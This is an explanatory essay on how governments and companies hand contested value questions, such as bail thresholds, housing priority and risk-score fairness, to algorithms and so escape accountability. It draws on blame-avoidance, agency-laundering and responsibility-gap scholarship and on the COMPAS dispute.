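# Handing contested value questions to AI systems to avoid public political conflict

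## What it means to hand a value question to a machine

Governments and companies use software to help decide who waits for trial in jail, whose benefit claim gets reviewed, who receives a donated organ and which posts stay online. Much of this software consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data and not only from hand-written rules. Some of the questions these systems help answer are factual. Others are contested value questions, on which people who agree about the facts still disagree because they rank the goods at stake differently. Letting a learned system settle such a question is a form of delegation, which means giving another person, body or system the power to make a decision that one has the authority to make oneself. Critics suspect that officials and companies often delegate these questions to avoid a public quarrel.

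Bail is a simple example, here with invented numbers. A court must decide which of 1,000 defendants to release before trial. A machine-learning system gives each defendant a risk score, an estimate of how likely police are to arrest that person again. If the court releases everyone with a score under 30 per cent, 700 people go home and police rearrest about 100 of them. If it raises the limit to 50 per cent, 200 more people go home and police rearrest about 80 more.

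Which rule is better depends on how bad a detention is and how bad a rearrest is. Let D be the cost of detaining one person and R the cost of one rearrest. Releasing a defendant whose risk is p has an expected cost of p × R; detaining the same defendant costs D. Release is the better choice whenever p × R is smaller than D, so the threshold, the score at which a prediction triggers an action, should sit at

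threshold = D / R

A court that uses a threshold of 0.3 therefore treats a rearrest as 3.3 times as bad as a detention, while a court that uses 0.5 treats it as twice as bad. The data don't favour either ratio. More data might make the scores more accurate, but two judges who agreed about every defendant's risk could still disagree about the threshold without either misreading the evidence.

The formula rests on the moral assumption that a detention does the same harm whether or not the detainee would have gone on to offend. Some people would count a detention as a harm only if the detainee would not have offended. If the harm of such a needless detention is F, the threshold becomes F / (F + R). A threshold of 0.3 then implies that a rearrest is 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention, and a threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad. Philosophers of science discuss such weighings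 as problems of inductive risk, which Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, explains for this setting as the relative social harm of false imprisonment and false release.

### Where the values enter

A threshold is easy to find because it is a single number. Designers choose the objective, the quantity a system is built to predict, maximise or minimise, before they set a threshold, and that choice settles more of the value question. Courts that use risk scores usually see a prediction of rearrest. Pruss argues that a judge who bases a sentence on that prediction has already taken a side on what punishment is for, since the prediction serves crime control and has no bearing on what an offender deserves for a past act. A strict retributivist would disregard even an accurate prediction. Choosing to predict rearrest rather than, say, conviction for a violent offence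 also determines which harms count, and an arrest records something the police did as well as something the defendant may have done.

Thresholds, and the weights that do the same job when a system pursues several goals, also appear outside the courts. Hatipoğlu, in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, describes an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged around 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Official figures showed that two-thirds of the high-risk referrals were legitimate, so the department reviewed two sound claims for each one that had something wrong with it. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how one ranks public money against claimants' dignity and their willingness to come forward at all, and, as Hatipoğlu writes, "no dataset can tell us how to rank these values".

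A model can also pick up values from its training examples. Suppose nobody at the court sets a threshold, and engineers instead fit a model to ten years of bail decisions. The model will roughly reproduce the ratio of D to R on which those judges acted, along with their inconsistencies and prejudices, and nobody need ever write the ratio down. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that sticking to the facts does not keep values out. Any finite body of data is consistent with many conclusions, so the builder of a model has to add assumptions to get a prediction at all. One is that the future will resemble the past, and where injustice shaped the past, the predictions will perpetuate it.

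Defenders of value-free science reply that the added assumptions should be chosen only for virtues such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, and never for moral or political aims. Johnson answers that nobody can keep to that rule for systems whose errors affect real people, because deciding how much evidence is enough means deciding which error is worse. The bail example supports her on the choice of threshold. It does not show that every part of the mathematics is political, but the argument that delegation is a problem does not depend on that stronger claim.

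Engineers can also train a model on stated preferences, such as the ratings people give to competing answers. This replaces the judges' values with the raters'. Someone must still choose the raters and decide what to do when they disagree.

Language models are learned systems that produce text and take instructions in ordinary prose, so a single undefined word in an instruction can conceal a value choice. An agency might tell a model to approve "reasonable" hardship requests, or a platform might tell one to remove "harmful" posts. If nobody defines the word, its meaning in practice comes from the model's training, and the person who wrote the instruction may not know what that meaning is. An outsider can work back from a threshold to a ratio, but would have to run hundreds of cases through a language model to infer its policy.

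Legislators handed off contested value questions long before computers existed. In 1890, American party leaders could not, or would not, agree on how far the national government should regulate monopolies. According to Graber's *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty* (1993), they drafted the Sherman Antitrust Act in vague terms so that the Supreme Court would have to decide its scope.

### Why officials pass divisive questions on

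The respectable explanation for delegation is that modern problems are complicated and legislators are short of time. In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, Fiorina (1982) called these reasons "largely rationalizations which scholars are too quick to believe", since politicians with an incentive to master a complex subject manage to do so. In an earlier conference version, *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1981), he had collected four other considerations from the literature: a belief that agencies regulate better, a wish to escape the political and other costs of regulating directly, ideologies that favor administrators, and uncertainty about how regulation would turn out. He drew no firm conclusion about their relative weight. Postell (2023) objects that much of the literature gives only a partial picture of delegation by reducing it to two motives, missing expertise and shifted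 responsibility.

Blame avoidance means arranging a decision so that its losers do not hold the decision-maker responsible. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, traced it to voters' tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same kind. Politicians facing such voters benefit more from avoiding unpopular decisions than from taking credit for popular ones. They therefore keep issues off the agenda, find scapegoats and pass decisions to others, among other tactics. They are also willing to give up discretion even where using it would win votes, which looks irrational at first.

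Weaver's main illustration was indexing, a kind of automation that ties a benefit or a tax bracket to inflation so that it changes each year without a vote. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) found that programmes making up more than a third of the United States federal budget were indexed. Legislators had given up the chance to vote for higher pensions in election years. He studied six areas, from food stamps to the pay of members of Congress, and concluded that legislators had cared more about avoiding blame for unpopular outcomes than about claiming credit for popular ones. An indexing rule, however, is a single formula that citizens can read and that the legislature voted for.

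Politicians can also avoid a contested question by leaving it to the courts, and Graber explains when they do. Parties form around issues that unite their members, and their leaders would rather not address a question that splits the party. Slavery in the western territories was such a question for the Democrats of the 1850s. In the Compromise of 1850 and the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, Congress included a special right of appeal to the Supreme Court in cases about title to slaves. One senator remarked that Congress had "enacted not a law but a lawsuit". President Buchanan promised in his inaugural address to submit cheerfully to whatever the Court decided, though he already knew what it would decide and had urged at least one Northern justice to join the majority. The ruling, *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, struck down the Missouri Compromise, which had kept slavery out of the northern territories.

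Graber thinks such manoeuvres move a dispute into the courts, where it does less damage at elections, rather than ending it. Activists spend their money on litigation, and politicians can deplore a ruling to one audience while telling another that the law requires them to obey it. Some politicians choose judges who they expect will announce a policy that they favour privately but cannot safely champion. His evidence consists of three histories (slavery, monopolies and abortion), which show that politicians have done this but not how often.

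Later work shows that politicians do not always try to avoid blame. *The politics of blame-seeking* (Flinders and Hinterleitner, 2024) describes some who court it from one part of society, and points out that Weaver himself never claimed that all politicians avoid it all the time. An official who delegates to avoid blame may also end up with more of it. In the survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders.

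### What a learned system adds

The plainest difference is scale. A judge with an unusual view of D and R affects the defendants in one courtroom, but a software threshold applies to every case the software processes, so changing one number can alter thousands of decisions overnight. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) cites an estimate that Britain's public services handle around a billion small transactions a year, many of them routine enough to automate.

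Software also looks neutral in a way that a politician does not. Hatipoğlu observes that once a value judgement has gone into a model, citizens meet it as a score or a flag and see a technical result instead of a political decision. Agencies and courts have always drawn some of the same authority from expertise and law, so software differs only in degree. Many people also doubt its neutrality. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey reported by Johnson, 40 per cent of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58 per cent thought that programs would always reflect it. Still, an official explaining an unpopular decision could find that 40 per cent receptive. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) starts from the premise that officials adopt algorithmic aids partly to justify difficult decisions.

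Handing a value question to a model can also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the answer. Accountability means having to explain a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. A legislature can summon the head of an agency, and an appeal court can read a judge's reasons. The Supreme Court issued its 1857 ruling under its own name and was publicly attacked for it. When a model produces the answer, the people responsible are those who chose its objective and threshold. An outsider may struggle to find them, and commercial secrecy can make the decision harder to question. Pruss describes a Wisconsin defendant, Loomis, who could not dispute the workings of the score in his sentencing file because they belonged to a company.

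Wuttke and colleagues treat government by AI as delegation and ask whether officials can understand the system's decisions, whether they can take the task back after losing their own expertise, and whether citizens can challenge the outcome. They tested the public's reaction in Britain with short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some run by people and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions highlighted a failure on any of these three points, trust and perceived control both fell sharply. The experiment measured feelings about imagined services, so it doesn't show how much control citizens actually lose. The results do suggest that officials who want to avoid conflict have a reason to advertise the efficiency and not mention the problems.

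### Telling avoidance from ordinary delegation

Most delegation is innocent. A health ministry that leaves the dose of a vaccine to pharmacologists is not running away from anything. Four signs, taken together, point to avoidance:

1. The delegator had the authority to settle the question.
2. The delegator knew that the question divided people.
3. Nobody stated beforehand which values the system should serve or how to weigh them.
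4. When people objected, the delegator pointed to the system.

A county might announce, after a public meeting, that it regards one rearrest as twice as bad as one detention, and then buy software to apply a threshold of 0.5. That county has delegated prediction and arithmetic. A neighbouring county, knowing that bail is contentious, might buy the same software, keep the vendor's default setting and tell families that the computer rated their jailed relatives high risk. Even if the two thresholds are identical, only the second county shows all four signs.

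The third sign is especially important, and people can disagree about whether it is present. The Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985 set targets for the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if Congress missed them. Time reported that when opponents challenged the act in court, Judge Antonin Scalia said Congress often delegates "difficult questions that it would rather not grapple with". But he denied that it had avoided the hard judgement here, since it had decided to balance the budget. A critic could answer that the painful question was which programmes to cut. Stating a goal in general terms is easy, and the sign is absent only when the goal is stated precisely enough to settle the cases people fight over.

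The signs can mislead in both directions. Indexing laws state openly that benefits should keep up with prices, so they lack the third sign, yet Weaver found blame avoidance behind them. An official who cites a score after a complaint may just be describing how the decision was made. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which officials arrange before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which begins once criticism arrives. The fourth sign on its own is evidence only of the reactive kind. A county may have bought its software for good reasons and discovered later that it could be used to deflect blame.

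Three claims therefore need separate evidence, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. Finding a value choice in the objective, the threshold, the training data or the prompt is enough to show that someone delegated it. Showing that they did so to avoid conflict requires evidence of motive, which the four signs can help provide. Showing that they escaped responsibility requires evidence of what voters, courts and regulators did afterwards.

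People who accept all this still judge the practice in four ways. Some say it hides who is responsible for a choice, which philosophers call agency laundering. Others reply that it makes trade-offs explicit, because somebody has to write down a ratio that judges and officials used to leave vague. A third group holds that some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs or fails someone, and that a society may be right to take a few of them out of public dispute. A fourth group, whose view is close to Hatipoğlu's, holds that a machine may apply values only after the public has settled them.

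## The charge that delegation hides who is responsible

An official who openly decides to jail more people before trial has to say why, but one who buys risk-scoring software can jail just as many and, when families complain, attribute the detentions to the software. Critics object to this even where the decision was defensible. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) compares it with money laundering. A criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business so that nobody asks where it came from. Someone who launders agency mixes their own decision with the workings of a committee, a bureaucracy or a computer, and people then question the wrong party.

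### The two department chairs

The main example involves delegating to people rather than to a computer. The chair of a university department controls its curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies (phlogiston is a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off). She could do it alone but doesn't want to face the anger of the phlogiston scholars. So she gives control of the curriculum to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. They vote to abolish it, and she tells the protesters that it was the committee's decision.

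Rubel and colleagues derive five conditions from this story. A person launders her agency when all of them hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of decision. The chair is in charge of the curriculum.
2. She ensures that another person, body or process helps to cause what happens in that area. The committee votes.
3. She credits the other party, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. Appointing a committee implies that its members will weigh the evidence fairly.
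4. She thereby obscures how much she caused herself. The committee seems to have abolished the courses, and the chair seems only to have convened it.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible. Nobody hears why she wanted the courses gone.

Much innocent delegation meets the first four conditions. In a variant called "Democratic Chair", the chair also wants to abolish the subject, and she knows that it has so few supporters that any full committee would vote against it. She refers the question to a committee anyway because she believes that departments should govern themselves. Her colleagues may still underestimate her part in the result. But she owes them an explanation only for setting up the committee, and the explanation they would naturally assume is the true one. Condition 5 therefore fails, and her delegation does not count as laundering.

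### Why the outcome is not the problem

Rubel and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that abolishing phlogiston studies was the right decision, and still think the first chair wronged her colleagues. They base this on their account of responsibility, in which a person is morally responsible for an event if she had a duty in that area, her action is a key part of the explanation, and she had the capacity to act responsibly, which includes access to the relevant facts. A ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship normally meets all three requirements. A person who is responsible is, in a phrase they take from the philosopher Angela Smith, "open, in principle, to demands for justification".

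The first chair escapes those demands. Her colleagues can't ask why she engineered the vote because they don't know she did. They can question the committee, but its members had different reasons from hers.

This makes the charge harder to answer than a complaint about errors or bias. A vendor can respond to errors by improving the model, but a more accurate score doesn't give a person the county's reasons for setting the threshold at 0.3. The argument also suits contested value questions, because people who can't agree on which bail outcomes are bad might still agree that whoever loses is entitled to reasons. A companion paper, *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020), likewise argues that the court could have wronged Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who could not examine his risk score, even if he would have received exactly the same sentence without it.

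School administrators have rated teachers with statistical models that estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores. According to Cathy O'Neil in Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, thousands of teachers who asked about the ratings heard "it's math, you wouldn't understand it". Houston's school district used such a model to decide whom to dismiss. It told teachers that it would not correct an individual score because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering. The district kept citing the model's reliability at measuring pupils' progress, not teachers' contribution to it, and so gave the teachers it fired a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs.

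### Facebook and Uber

In 2017 reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook would sell advertising aimed at people who had listed "Jew hater" in their profiles. Facebook's system classed the category, which had just over 2,200 members, as too small for an effective campaign and suggested adding other groups, including "Second Amendment". The company approved the advertisement with minor changes. After the story came out, Facebook explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users typed, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use.

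Rubel and colleagues believe her and still find all five conditions met. Facebook controls its platform. It let an automated process create the categories, and by selling them without human review it implied that they were relevant and acceptable. Talking about the algorithm then drew attention away from the company's choice to save money by not paying people to check the categories. Users typed the words, and any racist advertiser would be to blame for using them, but Facebook still has a duty to explain itself. Its promise to fix the problem doesn't remove that duty, and if anything confirms that the problem was within its control.

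Condition 4 is the weak point. Everyone knew that Facebook had built the system, so it isn't clear how much the company obscured. Experiments could test whether such explanations deflect blame. Even if Facebook laundered its agency, it may have delegated to save labour rather than to avoid conflict.

Uber's messages to its drivers show where the definition draws a line. The company's app reminds drivers that they are close to a goal, such as earning $50 in a shift, and offers them the next ride before the current one ends. Critics call this manipulative. Rubel and colleagues do not count it as laundering, because no one is in doubt about who is applying the pressure or why, and an Uber spokesperson described the practice frankly to a newspaper. (They add that if the prompts were strong enough to overpower a driver's will, Uber's part would be larger than it looks, and the verdict might change.)

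Uber also alerts drivers through the app when it expects surge pricing, the higher fares it charges when passengers outnumber cars. A driver heads for Times Square on New Year's Eve, many others do the same, and the extra cars bring the fare back to normal before she picks anyone up. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said that the market, not the company, set surge prices. Yet Uber wrote the pricing rule, and its message to drivers helped end the surge. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering because Uber presented something it had partly caused as a fact about the outside world.

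The surge case is the closer parallel to a value question, because a county that tells a family "the computer rated him high risk" also presents its choice of threshold as if it were a measurement.

### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

Laundering presupposes that somebody is responsible and hides it, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes machines for whose actions nobody is responsible. Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. Normally, the user is responsible when a machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does anything else. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour,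 so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will reduce waiting times overall, but could not have predicted that particular wait. Careful engineering would not have removed the risk either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and it would be unjust to hold any person responsible.

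Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether responsibility gaps really exist, but point out that claiming one can be a way of laundering. Another of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Perhaps nobody controlled the collision itself. But a company that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler has a lot to explain, and it would obscure this by saying that the learning process was too opaque for anyone to foresee the injury.

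Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. He argues that the programmer is not to blame for the false alarms because he did the best anyone could. That may be right, but it leaves no gap in responsibility for the value choice. Somebody knowingly ranked a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm and could defend that ranking to a patient. The same goes for a bail threshold. An official can explain why the line is at 30 per cent, even though nobody may be able to explain why a learned system gave one defendant 31 per cent and another 29. A gap is more plausible where the model has learned from old decisions how to weigh the two kinds of error and nobody has examined that weighting, though even then someone chose not to examine it.

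Later philosophers have questioned the gap on other grounds. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that one would not necessarily be a problem. John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps, because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which suggests he thinks someone could be held responsible.

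Blame can also land on a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines cited human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had left a troublesome filter unrepaired. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon said that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, but federal investigators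 later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking.

Elish says crumple zones can arise by accident or by design, and not every automated system has one. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the problem, investigators had had months to trace the fault to the software.

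A crumple zone forms among the people who operate a system, while laundering is done by someone above them who chose to use it. The two can occur together. In a later book chapter, also called *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham note that a person in the loop can serve as a means of laundering just as well as a machine. An agency could give its caseworkers a score and two minutes per file, call them the final decision-makers, and let them take the complaints.

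Frontline workers can pass the blame back, too. The Frisc's *What's Behind the Slow Overhaul of How SF Moves Homeless People* quotes a San Francisco mother whose family's score on the housing waiting list fell after she sent in hospital letters about her sick daughter. Staff at the charity helping her blamed the evaluation system. By the later chapter's standard, merely blaming a computer denies responsibility but isn't enough to count as laundering it. The staff may have been telling the truth, since nothing suggests they chose the formula.

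### A score in place of houses

Virginia Eubanks makes a political version of the charge. Her main example is Los Angeles, where a charity and the chamber of commerce launched coordinated entry in 2013. As she describes it in *High-Tech Homelessness* (American Scientist, 2018), a caseworker or volunteer asked a homeless person a long list of questions, including some about sexual assault, mental health and drug use, and an algorithm calculated a vulnerability score of up to 17. People who scored 3 or less got no housing help. A score from 4 to 7 qualified them to be assessed for a temporary rent subsidy, and 8 or more for permanent housing with support services. A second algorithm proposed a person for each vacancy.

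The county had 57,794 homeless people in 2017. Over about three years, the system had surveyed 31,124 people and matched 9,627 of them with housing or related help, which might have been only a few hundred dollars towards a deposit. Eubanks concludes that the system manages homelessness without solving it. She cites Gary Blasi, a lawyer and advocate for homeless people, who says that the problem is one of building homes, not systems engineering.

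Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality* (2018), has some sympathy for the caseworkers who use tools that rank homeless people for housing. She told NPR that she would not want to be the one who had to pick a handful of people out of 50,000. But she fears that such systems let a society "avoid some of the most pressing moral and political challenges of our time". She suggests that a ranking persuades comfortable people that the truly needy are getting help and that anyone still on the street must be unmanageable or criminal, and that public support for building homes then falls.

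Coda Story accuses city administrators of wilfully misusing the scoring tool to deflect attention from a problem they lacked the will to solve. But a city may have adopted a score simply to comply with federal funding rules. According to the *CESTTRR Final Report* (2023), from a research project to redesign the Los Angeles tool, the federal housing department has since 2012 required communities that take its money to standardise their assessments and put the most vulnerable first.

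Some of Eubanks's own evidence also counts against the claim of avoidance. Los Angeles voters had recently agreed to pay higher sales and property taxes to house homeless people, and the system's architect, Chris Ko, told her the system was "necessary but not sufficient". Eubanks does not compare Los Angeles with similar cities that had no ranking, which she would need to do to show that the ranking weakened public demand for housing.

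Later events gave some support to both her and her critics. Researchers found that the tool could favour some racial groups over others, and the agency in charge planned to drop it. But The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reported that the agency was still relying on it because no replacement was ready. The redesign produced an open argument about values. Stern's *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* (2024) describes an advisory board that included Reba Stevens, who had spent 21 years homeless. Stevens wanted to help people early, when they had just lost a job and could recover quickly, rather than start with those most likely to end up in hospital, in jail or dead. The other board members sympathised with her but concluded that the federal rule left them no choice.

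The old survey used points assigned by its designers. The new score is a simple learned system. Analysts fitted a linear regression to five years of records to find which answers predicted the worst outcomes. Eric Rice, who helped lead the project, told Stern that he had made an inadequate system fairer without solving the housing shortage. Elected officials have since reopened the question of who should get housing first. According to the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025), a council committee voted in December 2025 to ask whether federal rules require the city's ranking and whether a recent cut in the qualifying score had filled empty flats faster.

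The five conditions fit this case badly. A homelessness agency decides who gets the next home and how many homes there should be. The score helps to settle who is next, but its cut-offs are known and at least part of the argument about them was public. It plays no part in deciding how many homes to build, so condition 2 is not met on that question. Eubanks describes something closer to distraction than to laundering, because politicians never handed the question of supply to a machine, but the score may draw attention away from it.

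### Intent, ignorance and disclosure

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, though they think their definition allows for inadvertent laundering. None of its five conditions concerns motive. A county officer might believe a vendor's claim that its score is neutral, repeat the claim to families, and leave them with nobody to question about the threshold.

The two department chairs seem to count against this, since they want the same result, foresee the same vote and differ in their reasons for delegating. But they also differ in that the first chair picked the committee's members, whereas the second would have got the same vote from any full committee. Choosing an objective and a threshold is much like picking the members, because it fixes in advance how cases will tend to come out. On this reading, anyone who makes that choice owes an explanation for it,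 whatever their motive, though motive still affects how much blame they deserve.

Ignorance is a better excuse, but it applies in few cases. The first chair knew how her committee would vote, while an official who buys a learned system usually does not know what result it will produce for a particular person. Rubel and colleagues tie responsibility to what a person could reasonably have found out, so Facebook's share depends on whether it could have discovered the misuse. Most officials could find out a lot. A county that can't predict a single defendant's score can still run last year's cases through the software and learn how many people it would detain under a given limit. If a system's behaviour really can't be foreseen, the official still has to explain the decision to use it. The later chapter adds that setting up a system expressly to avoid accountability would be "preemptive laundering".

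Disclosure can defeat the charge. The same chapter describes a hypothetical agency that finds its staff's assessments of defendants arbitrary, replaces those assessments with a risk tool, and acknowledges that the tool has its own biases. This agency resembles the democratic chair. The decision to use the tool is what needs explaining, and nobody has hidden it. Rubel and colleagues similarly clear the court that sentenced Loomis of the charge, because the judge gave grounds of his own besides the score.

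But it matters what the delegator discloses. Facebook said publicly that an algorithm had made its categories, and Houston's teachers knew that a model was rating them. In both cases, the disclosure that a machine was involved served as the excuse. A disclosure that answers the charge has to cover the choices people made, which for the bail software means the objective, the threshold and the reasons for them. A county would have to announce all of this and take questions, which would start the public argument about bail that an official might have bought the software to avoid.

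## The reply that algorithms bring trade-offs into the open

Some scholars conclude that value choices are easier to find and dispute in software than in the decisions of human officials. A county that published its threshold would at least give people a definite rule to dispute, which judges deciding individually seldom do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decisions are often too ambiguous for a court to tell whether anyone discriminated, while an algorithm is specific enough to show how it trades one value against another. They add that this benefit depends on the law imposing suitable requirements and safeguards.

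### What an outsider can check

Designers have to write down a risk score's objective and threshold, and each fits on one line. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly treating someone as dangerous. Under the earlier formula for needless detentions, F / (F + R), a ratio of 2.6 means detaining everyone whose risk is above 28 per cent, and a ratio of 15 lowers that threshold to about 6 per cent. A citizen who finds 6 per cent outrageous can object to that figure. A judge also acts on some ratio, but may never have put a figure on it.

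An outsider can also run a program again. *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a process that awards some benefit and might be biased against a disadvantaged group. An auditor can confirm that the program never received applicants' group status, change the status in one file to see whether the result changes, or compare results across the whole population. The auditor can't rerun an official's decision this way, and the official can lie about her motives or sincerely believe she was fair when she wasn't.

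A commenter on the post pointed out that a learned system might infer group membership from other facts, so changing one field would reveal nothing, and that it might lower the group's chances by only 1 per cent. An auditor with enough cases can still detect a gap that small. If about half of applicants normally succeed, the auditor needs roughly 39,000 from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. A national benefits system has that many files, more than any single caseworker has.

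### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known attempt to check a score from outside began in Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to court records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Its counts give three different rates of success and failure:

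| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk (false negative rate) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended (positive predictive value) | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk.

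Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the label was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row shows. It called the pattern of errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica's published response quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often such labels are right, whereas a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labeled wrongly.

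The two percentages are easy to confuse. ProPublica itself wrote in that response that 45 per cent of higher-risk black defendants were misclassified, but the correct figure is 37 per cent (805 of 2,174). For higher-risk white defendants, it is 41 per cent. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious mistake in how the newsroom assembled its data, which had raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity remained.

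### Why someone has to choose

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness and ProPublica's could not both hold in Broward County. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates high risk.
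- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low risk.

Take a group of N people. The number of reoffenders is p × N, and the score correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so there are p × N × (1 − FNR) true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

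FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,200 people, 60 per cent of those flagged as high risk in each group reoffend, and the score misses 35 per cent of reoffenders. The first group has a base rate of 50 per cent, so 600 people reoffend and the score flags 390 of them. Since 60 per cent of those flagged reoffend, the score flags 650 people in all, including 260 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 260 out of the 600 who do not reoffend, or 43 per cent. The second group has a base rate of 40 per cent, so 480 people reoffend and the score flags 312 of them. It flags 520 people in all, including 208 of the 720 who do not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of 29 per cent.

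Nobody treated the groups differently in this example. The gap comes from the term p / (1 − p), which is 1 for the first group and two-thirds for the second. In Broward County the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Even with the white group's PPV and false negative rate, black defendants would, by the identity, have had a false positive rate of 38 per cent, against 23 per cent for white defendants.

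Someone therefore has to decide which equality to give up. In the invented example, a county could accept false positive rates of 43 per cent in the first group and 29 per cent in the second. It could lower the first group's rate to 29 per cent and keep the PPV at 60 per cent, but the score would then miss 57 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 per cent. Or it could equalise both error rates. If both groups had a false positive rate of 29 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent, a high-risk label would mean a 69 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 per cent in the second.

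Chouldechova thought that giving up equal PPV (the share of high-risk predictions that prove correct) might be the best choice in some cases, and suggested using a different cut-off for each group. She tried this kind of adjustment on the Broward data. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, her version was wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Its PPV stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants.

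The drawback of separate cut-offs is that two people with the same score can get different labels because of their race. If a cut-off expresses how bad a detention is compared with a rearrest, having two implies that the comparison differs by race, unless the county explains that it is also trying to spread mistakes evenly. People who accept every figure can still disagree about whether labeling equal scores differently is worse than unequal false alarms. Corbett-Davies (2016) and his co-authors wrote in The Washington Post that "a subtle ethical question" was at the heart of the dispute.

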